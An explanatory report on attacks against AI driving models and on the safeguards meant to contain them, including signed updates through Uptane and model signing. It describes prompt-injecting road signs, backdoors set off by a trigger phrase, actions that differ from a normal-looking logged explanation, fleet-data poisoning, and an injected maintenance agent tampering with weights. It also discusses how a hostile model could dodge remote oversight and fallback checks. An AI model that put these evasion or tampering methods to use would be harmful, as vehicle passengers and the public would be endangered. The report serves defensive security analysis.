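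A wrong diagnosis does the most damage when it leads to the wrong remedy. If a sign caused the crash, restoring the approved weights will have no effect, because the vehicle was already using them, and the next vehicle to pass the sign may make the same mistake. If someone altered the weights, removing a suspicious sign will leave the altered model in place.

Signs may also leave the least evidence. Burbano and colleagues assume that an attacker could use a removable display and delete the message afterwards. An investigator would then have to rely on the vehicle's camera recordings and keep the original frames, because a list of detected objects may not include the sign's words.

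Some models also produce a written explanation of what they are doing, but an investigator should not rely on it alone. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) examines attacks designed to change a model's action without changing its text, including attacks on a driving model called Alpamayo. These attacks alter the image inside the computer rather than using a roadside sign. If one worked, the logged explanation could look normal while the vehicle did something else.

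### Where the cases overlap

A sign can trigger a backdoor in the model. A witness could not tell this from a misleading sign, and checking the weights would not settle the question. The most direct test is to show the recorded images to a model built without the suspect training data or base model. If that model responds normally, a backdoor becomes more likely, although it might just be harder to mislead than the original model.

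If a sign contains words, rewording it may help distinguish prompt injection from a backdoor. A prompt works through its meaning, which is why CHAI's signs could succeed in several languages. A backdoor may respond to a particular phrase or pattern whatever it means, as BackdoorVLA did with a phrase and an object. If a translation has the same effect, prompt injection is the better explanation. The test can mislead, though, because colour alone decided whether some of CHAI's signs worked.

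A misleading sign could also affect later versions of the model. Developers train on recordings from their fleets, so a drive that went wrong because of a sign could enter the training data. One such recording would probably have little effect, and a developer that flags bad driving may correct it. An attacker who placed many signs and got the resulting drives accepted as good examples would poison the training data without entering the developer's systems.

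Prompt injection can also lead to a changed model if the AI that reads the text has permission to change software. Burbano and colleagues imagined a sign that makes a drone reboot or delete its owner's account, but they tested neither. A sign cannot make a driving model rewrite its own weights if the model can output only a trajectory. The risk is greater with an AI agent, a model that can use software tools by itself. For example, a maintenance agent might be able to read a vehicle's logs and camera images and install files. If it followed an instruction in one of those images, it could tamper with the driving model's weights or replace the model. The operator would then have to restore the approved weights and remove the agent's permission to install files unchecked, or the same text could cause the change again.

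## What can stop the vehicle when no one is driving

The operator needs time to detect changed weights and restore the approved ones. Until then, a vehicle may be on the road with a malicious control model and no human driver to brake. The table lists five safeguards that could still limit the harm. It gives typical arrangements because designs vary and companies publish little about them.

| Safeguard | What it observes | What it can override | What it may share with the control model |
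|---|---|---|---|
| Safety controller with fixed limits | Each command, and the vehicle's speed and steering angle | Commands outside the limits | Often only the update path |
| Independent collision check | The planned trajectory and the objects around it | The trajectory, usually by braking | Often the sensors, sometimes the perception model and computer |
| Move to a minimal risk condition | Faults, lost connections and places to stop | The rest of the trip | Often everything, because the driving system carries out the move |
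| Remote assistance | Images and data from the vehicle, usually after it requests help | Very little, because the driving system can reject advice | Sensors, radio link and the driving system |
| Fleet-wide stop | Reports from vehicles, staff and the authorities | Permission to keep driving | Radio link and usually the driving system |

The last column matters more in an attack than in an ordinary breakdown. A second computer is a good backup against hardware faults because two computers are unlikely to fail by chance at the same time. But an attacker with root access to a computer can switch off any check that runs on it, and one who controls the update service and has the signing key may be able to send out an altered check with the altered model.

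### Fixed limits on steering and braking

The simplest safety controller compares each command with a stored limit, which may depend on speed, and reduces any command that exceeds it. It has no information about the street. The program can run on a small separate chip with its own speed and steering sensors, and it is short enough for engineers to examine line by line.

The difficulty is choosing the limit. Suppose the controller caps sideways acceleration at 3 metres per second squared, which is firm but not extreme for a car in a bend. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the tightest curve it allows has a radius of 15² ÷ 3 = 75 metres. If the car starts out straight, the distance it moves sideways in 1.5 seconds is about:

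½ × 3 × 1.5² = 3.4 metres

Even with sideways acceleration capped at 3 metres per second squared, a hostile model could move the car roughly the width of a traffic lane, into the oncoming lane, in 1.5 seconds. Lowering the cap to 1 metre per second squared would lengthen this to 2.6 seconds, but at 15 metres per second the car could then no longer take a bend with a radius under 225 metres or swerve around a child. Sato and colleagues' road patches worked against openpilot even though it limited how fast the steering could change.

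A command can be dangerous even if it doesn't change the car's speed or direction. A car that holds a steady 54 km/h towards a red light is within every limit on steering, braking and acceleration. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (Higgins, Jha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who swaps the categories for red and green traffic lights in the vehicle's software, so that the car drives through a red light. The paper did not test this attack, but a limit on commands would not catch it.

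The same command can be correct on one street and lethal on another, depending on what is around the vehicle, so any fixed limit loose enough for normal driving also allows some harmful driving. Fixed limits are still useful because they prevent the most violent swerves and can slow other swerves enough for another safeguard to act.

### Checking the path for collisions

A collision check compares the planned trajectory with the positions of nearby objects and brakes if they conflict. It does not matter to the check why the control model chose that trajectory. Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, use a simple measure of the remaining margin, which they call the safety potential:

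safety potential = (distance the vehicle can travel without hitting anything) − (distance it needs to stop)

The stopping distance assumes the hardest braking that is still comfortable. If that is 3 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 15² ÷ (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres to stop. With a stopped car 50 metres ahead, the safety potential is 12.5 metres. If the stopped car is 30 metres ahead, the safety potential is −7.5 metres, and only harder braking or a swerve can prevent a crash.

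The check is only as reliable as its information about the road. If it uses the perception model's list of objects, it will miss a pedestrian whenever that model does. A separate network avoids this problem, but if it uses the same cameras, a covered lens or an altered camera feed will give both of them bad data. The check could have its own radar, although a simple radar may not reliably distinguish a stopped car from a metal sign over the road. An end-to-end model may not produce a list of objects, in which case the designer has to build a second perception system for the check.

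A check that tests only for collisions will let the car run a red light if the junction is empty. Waymo's validation layer also covers traffic law, which is one reason it is more complicated than a collision check and itself relies on AI.

### The 2020 malware study and the role of timing

An early study by Jha and colleagues, at the University of Illinois and NVIDIA, showed how much an attacker gains by choosing the right moment. Their program, RoboTack, altered the pictures from one camera before they reached Baidu's Apollo driving software, without changing any weights. Apollo was driving a simulated car with two cameras and a lidar, and the altered pictures made it misjudge where another road user was going. For instance, a pedestrian crossing the road could seem to vanish, or a parked car could seem to pull out. The researchers assumed that the attacker had Apollo's source code and access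 to the live camera feed, but could not forge the commands to the steering and brakes.

RoboTack, the attack program, contained a small neural network that estimated how far the safety potential would fall if the attack ran for a given number of camera frames. The network's inputs were the distance, relative speed and relative acceleration of the nearest road user. The program waited to attack until the predicted safety potential was low enough.

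| | RoboTack chose the timing | Same attack at random times | Target, false movement and timing all random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 299 of 568 runs (52.6%) | 29 of 568 (5.1%) | 0 of 131 |
| Forced emergency braking | 640 of 851 runs (75.2%) | 230 of 851 (27.0%) | 3 of 131 (2.3%) |

The paper's headline claim, that RoboTack caused 33 times as many forced emergency stops as random attacks, comes from comparing the first column with the last. In the last column, almost everything about the attack was random, and the simulated traffic was different too. Comparing the first column with the middle one is a better measure of the effect of timing alone. Good timing produced ten times as many accidents in that comparison, but fewer than three times as many emergency stops.

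The researchers counted a run as an accident if the safety potential fell below 4 metres, because the simulator halted when objects came closer than 4 metres. The 52.6 per cent is therefore the share of runs in which the margin became dangerously small, and some of those runs might have ended without contact.

Apollo attempted emergency braking in every run that ended in an accident, but it had too little road left to stop. Hiding a pedestrian took 14 altered frames, or less than a second at 15 frames per second, and 82.6 per cent of those runs ended in an accident. Hiding a vehicle took 48 frames, or 3.2 seconds, and succeeded in only 31.7 per cent of runs. The researchers attribute the gap to the lidar, which recognised vehicles from further away than pedestrians. This is decent evidence for giving a collision check a second kind of sensor, since the attack succeeded less often when the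 lidar could recognise the hidden object earlier.

The attack could also cause harm by making the car brake. When RoboTack made a parked vehicle seem to move into the car's lane, Apollo braked hard unnecessarily in 94.6 per cent of runs. On a busy road, that could injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision. Making a collision check more sensitive means it misses fewer real obstacles, but it also gives an attacker more ways to trigger it.

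The study is old, was done entirely in simulation, and tested no defences. But its point about timing applies more strongly to a hostile control model, which already receives much of the information that RoboTack had to work out from a camera. An attacker could train the model to behave well until someone is closer than the stopping distance. How much this would help the attacker is uncertain, because timing made little difference when Zhao and colleagues tested openpilot in risky traffic.

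### Distance covered during a delay

In this example, the same car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stopped lorry 40 metres ahead, and the hostile model holds that speed. We assume that the brakes, once applied, slow the car at 6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. The car then needs 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop, plus 15 metres for each second before the brakes are applied.

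| Delay before braking | Distance covered in the delay | Total distance to stop | What happens at the lorry | Safeguard that might act this fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 7.5 m | 26 m | The car stops 14 m short | Onboard collision check |
| 2 seconds | 30 m | 49 m | The car hits it at about 37 km/h | Onboard fault monitor that waits to confirm a problem |
| 10 seconds | 150 m | 169 m | The car hit it at 54 km/h, more than 7 seconds earlier | Remote staff or a fleet-wide command |

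The delays are examples, not measurements of any product. Only the collision check prevents this crash. The safety controller does not intervene, however fast it is, because a steady speed is within its limits. A 2-second delay still leaves time to remove about half of the car's kinetic energy before the impact, which could make injuries less severe.

The remaining distance matters more than the delay. If the lorry were 200 metres away, even the 10-second response would be enough. If a pedestrian stepped out 15 metres ahead, even an instant response would not stop the car in time. A hostile model that acted only at such a moment would defeat every safeguard in the table except a low speed. Remote staff are more useful against slower harms, such as a car blocking a junction or taking its passenger to the wrong place.

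### Reaching a minimal risk condition

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies about their remote staff, and their replies also describe what the vehicles do when help does not arrive. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, says its trucks will carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if a request for help goes unanswered. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says its vehicles can pull over and reach a minimal risk condition without any connection. Motional says its vehicles make a controlled stop if the connection fails while staff are helping.

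In all of these accounts, the driving system itself carries out the manoeuvre. That is sensible when the fault is a lost connection, a broken sensor or a confusing road. It offers little protection if the fault is in the control model, because the altered weights may also control the manoeuvre. Waymo says in its letter that its driving system has redundant computers, sensors and software. A second computer helps if the first breaks, but if both load the same altered weights, they will produce the same wrong trajectory.

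Something also has to start the manoeuvre. Engineers often use a watchdog, a timer that raises an alarm if a program stops sending output. A watchdog would detect a model that crashed or ran too slowly, but not a hostile model that kept sending a plausible trajectory every 50 milliseconds.

A fallback that works against a hostile model would need its own computer, its own way of detecting danger, and a connection to the brakes that the driving computer cannot block. A simple fallback could brake in a straight line, which takes 2.5 seconds from 15 metres per second. On a bend with a radius of 75 metres, however, the car would stop about 2.3 metres outside its path, which could put it in the oncoming lane or on the pavement. To avoid that, the fallback must at least follow the lane, and to pull over it must also find a clear space. Each added function makes the fallback more like the system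 it is supposed to replace and gives an attacker more to alter.

Where the vehicle stops can matter as much as whether it stops, because a car stopped in a quiet street is mostly a nuisance, but one stopped in the fast lane of a motorway at night may cause a crash. Waymo has built a tool for this situation that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped vehicle to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. Waymo said in its letter that nobody had used the tool outside training by February 2026.

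### What remote staff can do

The companies say that their remote assistance staff are not backup drivers. Waymo's staff answer specific requests from the driving system, which can reject their advice, and do not watch the vehicles continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 people are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The median one-way signal delay is about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers less than 4 metres in 250 milliseconds.

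Network delay is only a small part of the wait, however, because someone has to read the request and respond. Waymo's letter gives the average time for the whole exchange as "a matter of seconds". According to the letter, these requests are not meant to help the vehicle avoid a collision in real time, and the driving system usually resolves the question itself before anyone replies.

Two features of this design would help an attacker. The driving system controls when to request help, so a hostile model could simply never send a request. If staff noticed something wrong anyway, the driving system could ignore their instructions. Aurora presents the second feature as a security benefit, because neither its own staff nor an intruder can remotely control a truck's steering, brakes or accelerator. This does protect against someone who breaks into the remote-assistance centre, but it also prevents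 staff from stopping a vehicle that is running a hostile model. A narrow exception could help, such as a command, accepted by a separate computer, that can only stop the vehicle.

Tesla gives its staff more control than the others. According to Tesla's letter, they can take direct control as a last resort, but only from a standstill, at up to 2 mph, or up to 10 mph if the driving system grants access. They could therefore move a stranded robotaxi but not stop a speeding one. They can also reboot a vehicle's systems. If that includes the driving computer, a reboot would undo tampering in memory but not in storage. Passengers can request help too, so remote staff can learn of a problem without a request from the control model.

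All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would not act on unsafe advice from remote staff. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, disputes this with a case examined by US transport accident investigators, in which a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. One case cannot show how often the onboard system fails to catch bad advice, and all seven companies refused to disclose how often staff intervene. But the case does mean that remote assistance can cause harm as well as prevent it.

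### Stopping a whole fleet

An operator that suspects its control model has been altered may want to take every vehicle off the road at once. San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 gives some idea of what that involves, although it was not an attack and there is no suggestion that anyone had changed Waymo's software.

On 20 December, a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of the city. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of these requests created a backlog. Some vehicles waited for an answer and added to the congestion.

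City officials describe more serious consequences. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Two months later, Waymo's whole fleet in six cities was only about twice that size, so the figure may count stops rather than cars. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three vehicles obstructed the emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

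If 70 remote assistants each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 140 requests a minute. That is enough when requests arrive at scattered times, but if 1,000 vehicles send requests at once, the last one waits about seven minutes. Remote assistance therefore depends on requests being spread out, and a fault in a model shared by the whole fleet could make many vehicles need help at once, as a power cut did.

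Waymo eventually paused the service, told its vehicles to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned the company's chief executive to ask for the cars to be taken off the road. So a fleet-wide stop is possible, but this one began after the disruption was well under way, and it relied on working control models that could find somewhere to park.

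Clearing the streets afterwards was a separate problem. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so one car might have to move before the next could. A system that treats each vehicle as independent handles this badly.

To work against a hostile model, a stop command would need to reach a computer that can cut the model off. The attacker might block the radio link. To counter this, the operator could regularly send each vehicle permission to keep driving, and the vehicle would stop if the permission failed to arrive. But any widespread loss of the mobile network would then halt the entire fleet, perhaps during an emergency like San Francisco's. Letting vehicles finish their current trip at low speed when they lose the signal would reduce the harm from both attacks and outages, but not eliminate it.

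The stop command is also a target, because someone who could issue it could block a city's ambulances without altering a control model. Ruter raised a similar concern when it concluded that Yutong could in theory stop its buses.

### One fault in 3,871 vehicles

Waymo's recall of June 2026, also not the result of an attack, shows how a single software fault can affect a whole fleet. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, covers 3,871 vehicles and estimates that all of them had the defect. The vehicles could enter freeway construction zones and drive through at speed because the software failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

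The file gives the following sequence:

- On 11 and 19 April, there were six events in Phoenix in which vehicles drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its vehicles recognised and responded to closures.
- On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.
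- On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall.
- On 16 June, Waymo began installing new software, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had it. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June.

These vehicles were driving in a way that would be normal on an open freeway, so a limit on steering or braking would not have triggered. A simple collision check would not have triggered either until a worker or a machine was in the way. The file does not describe what Waymo's validation layer did, but if it was running, it did not keep these vehicles out.

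The fault was present in every vehicle, but the file describes only 13 events. A fault in a shared model can be rare on any one trip and still appear regularly across a fleet, whereas one human driver's blind spot is not copied into thousands of other drivers. If a hidden behaviour occurred at random on one trip in 100,000, a test of 10,000 trips would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Across Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, it would occur about four times a week.

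Restricting where the vehicles could go was the fastest remedy. It took one day in May, while the first software updates came four weeks later. An operator that suspected tampering could likewise keep its vehicles off freeways or below a certain speed while it investigated. This works only if the restriction does not rely on the suspect model. Even if the operator stopped assigning freeway trips, a maliciously altered model could still drive onto a freeway, so a separate computer would have to enforce the restriction.

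Two other recalls show that this has happened more than once. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers vehicles that stopped for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers vehicles that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* puts the number of vehicles in the flooding recall at 3,791. By the time Waymo filed each report, all the affected vehicles had received new software or an interim fix.

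Waymo could act quickly because it owns the vehicles and knows what software each one runs. But a channel that can send a repair to the whole fleet can spread a fault just as fast, which is the argument for releasing updates in stages. In an attack through the update service, the operator would have to regain control of the channel before using it to send a repair, and until then it would need another way to keep the vehicles parked.

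### Drones and robots that cannot simply stop

Standing still is usually the safest state for a car. Many other machines that run similar models have no equivalent safe state. If a four-rotor drone loses power 50 metres above the ground, it hits the ground about three seconds later at more than 100 km/h, ignoring air resistance. A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving forward to stay in the air.

The minimal risk condition for a drone is a controlled landing, which requires working motors, the ability to stay level and a suitable place to land. Hovering can delay the landing, but only until the battery runs down. Many drones have a separate flight controller that keeps the aircraft level while another computer sets the route. The flight controller can therefore hold the drone steady while ignoring commands from a hostile model. It can also enforce a maximum height or keep the drone inside a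 fixed area, as long as its position data is genuine.

Choosing where to land is harder to separate from the AI. A sign could mislead a fallback that used a vision-language model to pick an emergency landing site, as in the CHAI experiments. Flying back to the starting point does not require recognising a safe surface, but the route may be blocked or too long for the battery. A parachute needs neither a route nor a working model, but the drone must be high enough for it to open, and the wind determines where the drone comes down.

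A small delivery robot on wheels is closer to a car. It can normally stop on the pavement without hurting anyone, and delays matter less at walking speed. At 1.5 metres per second, it travels 3 metres during a 2-second delay, instead of 30. But stopping on a pedestrian crossing or a tram line leaves the robot in front of traffic, so its safety controller should allow it to finish crossing slowly before it halts. The controller must then rely on some part of the system to identify where the crossing ends.

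Robots with legs are harder to stop safely because they need constant small corrections to stay upright. Cutting the power to a human-sized robot may make it fall on someone standing nearby. It is safer to lower the robot into a crouch before removing the power, but the program that does this has to keep running after the hostile model has been disconnected. Brakes in the joints of an industrial robot arm can hold it still without power. If the arm has already pinned someone against a wall, the brakes will keep them trapped, so rescuers need a way to release the joints by hand.

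## Signed updates and proof of origin

A malicious model can cause a crash before any safeguard stops the vehicle, so developers try to keep unapproved weights from loading. The developer signs each weights file, and the vehicle checks the signature before installing the file. The strength of this protection depends mainly on how many keys an attacker would have to steal and whether the vehicle checks the signature again after installation.

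### One weights file from developer to vehicle

Suppose a developer has finished testing a new control model and stored its weights in a 2-gigabyte file. The developer first calculates the file's hash, a short fingerprint that anyone with the file can recalculate. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits whatever the size of the file. Changing w₁ from −4 to 4 in the toy steering network flips one bit of that network's file but changes about half the bits of its hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

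A hash alone does not help if the attacker can replace both the file and the hash, so the developer also signs the hash. One signature method, RSA, uses a secret key and a matching public key. In a toy version, the secret key is 7, the public key is 3, and both sides divide by 33 and keep the remainder. Say the file's hash is 4:

- The developer calculates 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
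- The vehicle calculates 16³ = 4,096 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash.

If someone alters the file so that its hash becomes 5, the vehicle still gets 4 from the signature and rejects the file. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the secret key, but real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long. The vehicle stores only the public key, so an attacker who takes a vehicle apart does not find the secret key needed to sign files.

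Whether the vehicle rejects a changed file depends on when the change happens.

| Change | What the vehicle finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the developer signs the file | The hash and signature both match | The vehicle installs the altered weights |
| On the update server or in transit, file only | The hash differs from the signed one | The vehicle rejects the download |
| On the update server or in transit, file and hash | The signature does not fit the new hash | The vehicle rejects the download |
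| In the vehicle's storage, after installation | Nothing, unless it checks again | A check at start-up can reject the file |
| In working memory, after loading | Nothing, because the stored file still matches | The vehicle drives on the altered weights |

### How Uptane divides the job of approval

If a developer has only one signing key, an attacker who steals it can approve any file for the whole fleet. Uptane, an update framework for vehicles, is designed to limit the damage from such a theft. Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues (*Uptane*, 2016) adapted it from TUF, a system that protects collections of ordinary software.

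Uptane uses two repositories. The image repository stores the update files and signed lists of them. People manage it and might change it only every two weeks or month, so they can keep the most important keys offline, for example on a USB stick in a safe. The director repository selects the file each vehicle should install. This automated service signs new instructions whenever a vehicle requests them, so most of its keys must be online, where an intruder on the server could use them.

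Each repository has four signing roles. Uptane's deployment guide suggests how many keys each role should have and where to keep them. "Three of four" means that any three of a role's four keys must sign.

| Role | What it signs | Keys for the director repository | Keys for the image repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for all four roles | Offline, five of eight | Offline, five of eight |
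| Targets | The name, size and hash of each update file | Online, one key | Offline, three of four |
| Snapshot | Which versions of the Targets lists belong together | Online, one key | Online or offline, one of two |
| Timestamp | Whether anything new is available | Online, one key | Online or offline, one of two |

Every signed list has a version number and an expiry date. In the guide's examples, the Root list expires after about a year and the director's other lists after about a day.

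Uptane's standard sets out what happens when the new weights reach a vehicle. In outline:

1. The vehicle sends the director a signed report of the software it has installed.
2. It gets the current time from a secure source. The guide advises against using GPS for this, because attackers can fake the civilian signal.
3. It downloads the director's four lists. For each one it checks the signatures, the expiry date and that the version number has not gone down.
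4. It reads the name, size and hash of the new weights file from the director's Targets list, along with the serial number of the computer that should install it.
5. It checks the image repository's lists in the same way, and confirms that both repositories give the same size and hash for the file.
6. It downloads the weights, recalculates the hash and installs the file only if the hash matches.
7. It reports what it has installed, so that the director can compare this with what it sent.

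This is full verification. Some of a vehicle's computers have too little memory or processing power for it, so Uptane lets them do partial verification, checking only the director's Targets list. A driving computer that can run a large neural network can easily do full verification. A safety controller on a small, cheap chip might not be able to, even though the vehicle may depend on that controller when the control model is hostile. Kuppusamy and colleagues recommend full verification for every safety-critical computer, so a designer should choose a safety controller powerful enough to do it.

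### What an attacker can do with stolen keys

An intruder who takes over the director's server, including its online keys, can tell each vehicle which file to install, but the driving computer will reject any file missing from the image repository's signed list. The intruder can withhold updates or send incompatible combinations of approved files, but cannot supply new weights. Computers that use partial verification are less well protected. The guide warns that an attacker who has the director's Targets key and can send messages on the vehicle's network could make these computers install malicious software.

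A single online key is less useful to a thief, and how useful depends on the key. A thief who has only the director's Timestamp key and can intercept the vehicle's traffic could keep certifying an old list as current, which would hold back updates but would not put a new file in the vehicle. Theft of the director's Targets key is more dangerous, because a computer using partial verification checks only signatures made with that key.

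An attacker needs the director's online keys, the image repository's Snapshot and Timestamp keys, and enough Targets keys to approve the file to get a malicious control model accepted under full verification. If three of the four Targets keys must sign, the attacker has to steal three offline keys. If each key independently had a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least three being stolen would be about 4 in a million. The risks are not independent if all the keys are in the same safe, so the guide recommends keeping them apart.

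An outside supplier can be a weaker point. Uptane lets a carmaker delegate the signing of certain files to the company that makes them. The guide's minimum for a supplier is a signature from one of two keys, so that a spare exists if one is lost. Under the same assumption, the chance of losing at least one of the two is about 2 per cent a year. A carmaker that buys its control model from another company should therefore insist on a higher threshold for that file. This is consistent with the guide's general advice to set higher thresholds where more of a vehicle's computers are at risk.

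The worst theft would be of five of the eight Root keys for both repositories, because the thief could then name new keys for every role. After a smaller theft, the remaining Root holders can cancel the stolen keys and issue new ones. The guide still recommends updating the affected vehicles by hand, usually at a dealership, because it is hard to confirm that a compromised computer has accepted a remote repair. A robotaxi operator could make these updates at its depots, although it might have to tow the vehicles there.

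### Old, withheld and mismatched files

An attacker may be able to do harm with files that the developer has already signed. In a rollback attack, the attacker sends an older version that has a known weakness. For example, release 41 of a control model might be easy to mislead with road patches. Release 42 might fix this, but the signature on release 41 would still be valid. To prevent rollback, Uptane attaches a release counter to each file, and the vehicle refuses any file whose counter is lower than that of its current version.

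The counter also makes legitimate rollbacks harder. An operator that finds a fault in release 42 and wants to return to release 41 has to list the old weights again under a higher counter, and the people holding the offline keys have to sign the new list. To avoid some of this work, the developer can give interchangeable releases the same counter and raise it only when a release fixes something dangerous. The guide advises against leaving the counter unchanged forever, because anyone who took over the director could then install any old version.

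A freeze attack keeps a vehicle on the version it already has. The attacker blocks the new lists and repeats the old ones, which still have valid signatures. Expiry dates limit how long this can go unnoticed, so the vehicle needs a reliable clock. But expiry dates do not deliver the missing update, and Uptane expects a computer to keep starting with its installed software after the lists expire. A Waymo robotaxi frozen before the June 2026 recall would still have had the construction-zone fault, and the operator would have had to notice and take it off the road.

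Files that are safe separately can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose release 42 changes the unit in which the perception model reports distances and updates the control model to match. A vehicle that installed only the new control model would misjudge every distance, like the substitute model that confused feet and metres, even though both of its models had valid signatures. Kuppusamy and colleagues propose broadcasting the same lists to all of a vehicle's computers at once, so that an attacker cannot easily show them different versions. The installation reports also let the director detect when only part of an update has arrived. If the attacker controls the director, the vehicle needs its own check of which versions are compatible. Uptane allows the vehicle to do this check, but by default the director does it.

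### Tests of Uptane and evidence of its use

Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, used software to search Uptane's design for flaws. They rediscovered all five known vulnerabilities and found six new ones, according to Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates*. The Uptane standards body acknowledged the findings and suggested changes to the specification. Hagen and colleagues also report that Kirk and others had earlier run attacks on real hardware and found that freeze attacks became possible if a developer left out the expiry checks, which means a vehicle can follow most of Uptane and still lack one of its main protections.

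Mahmood, Nguyen and Shaikh (2022), in *Systematic threat assessment and security testing of automotive over-the-air (OTA) updates*, attacked Uptane's sample code. The code resisted many of the attacks but was vulnerable to eavesdropping and denial of service. Neither would let an attacker install different weights, but an eavesdropper could copy the approved weights and study them. The Uptane project has since marked the code as obsolete.

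Hagen and colleagues, one of whom works at Volvo Cars, studied a different framework called UniSUF. They used a tool that searches for any way an attacker with complete control of the network could break the protocol, and proved that UniSUF keeps confidential data secret and rejects altered or outdated software. The proof assumes that the vehicle's root certificate is genuine. It covers only a mathematical description of the protocol, so a programming mistake in a real vehicle could still let an attacker in.

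Uptane claims that several major carmakers, which it does not name, have adopted the framework and that this will bring it to millions of vehicles. Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system for cars, includes an Uptane client, but Uptane acknowledges that one version of that client removes the Uptane checks for users who find them too complex. A buyer therefore cannot rely on the label "Uptane-compatible" to judge how well a vehicle protects its weights, and would need to ask which checks the vehicle performs.

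### Secure boot and weights that load later

An update check verifies a file when the vehicle installs it, while secure boot verifies software every time the vehicle starts. The chip permanently stores the first program to run, along with a public key or the key's hash, where an attacker cannot rewrite them. That program checks the signature on the bootloader, the bootloader checks the operating system, and the operating system may check the driving program. If any check fails, the next program does not run.

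In the design by Kuppusamy and colleagues, the bootloader compares the computer's software with the signed lists before running it. They assume that a single image contains every file the computer needs. If the weights are in that image and an attacker alters them in storage, the next start will fail. The computer can then start from the previous version, if it has enough storage to keep one.

A developer may store the weights separately from the driving program because they are large and may change more often. Secure boot might then check the operating system and the driving program and finish successfully, but the driving program could still load altered weights from a folder that secure boot did not check.

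The driving program should check the weights against a signed hash as it loads them. It should first copy the file into memory, then hash and load that copy, so that an attacker can't swap the file between the check and the loading. At 1 gigabyte per second, checking a 2-gigabyte file takes two seconds, which is short enough for the start of a robotaxi's shift. Detecting changes made in memory after loading requires further checks while the vehicle is running.

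### Signatures and records for models

Weights can pass through several teams or companies before they enter a vehicle's update system. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) points out that the team that trains a large base model is usually not the team that puts it into service. Its OpenSSF Model Signing project (OMS) provides a way to sign a model at any of these handovers. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the tool calculates a hash for each of the model's files and lists the hashes in a manifest. The signature covers the whole set, so checking it would reveal a change even if someone replaced only the weights and left the settings files alone.

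In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the first full version of Model Signing (*Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). Developers can use it to sign a model with an ordinary key pair, a certificate or Sigstore, which ties signatures to an online identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that two large model collections, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, have integrated the specification.

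Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) came out in October 2025, labelled "alpha" (an early version), and was still the latest release listed in May 2026.

A signature does not record how the developer made the model. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion by ralphbean on the project's GitHub page, distinguishes a signature from two other kinds of record. One is provenance in the format of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that grades how trustworthy a build process is. Its first build level requires a record of the build. The second requires a hosted build service to sign that record, and the third also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and from the signing key. The other kind of record is a bill of materials, which lists a product's components. For a model, these include the training datasets and any base model.

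| Record | What it documents | What it could expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMS signature | Who approved the files, and their hashes | Weights that someone swapped after signing | Anything harmful in the weights when the developer signed them |
| SLSA provenance | The code, inputs and build service behind a file | A file that someone built outside the normal process | Bad code or data that went through the normal process |
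| Bill of materials | Components, datasets and base models | Every product that uses a component later found to be compromised | Anything its author left out or did not know about |

A bill of materials would be especially useful if researchers found a backdoor in a popular base model, because each company could look up which of its driving models were derived from that base model. The list would not reveal the backdoor.

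SLSA was designed for ordinary software, and support for models is less developed. *Signing ML Artifacts*, a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes signed provenance as a goal for future releases of OpenSSF's tool. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for bills of materials, already have fields for models and datasets, but developers still have to fill them in accurately.

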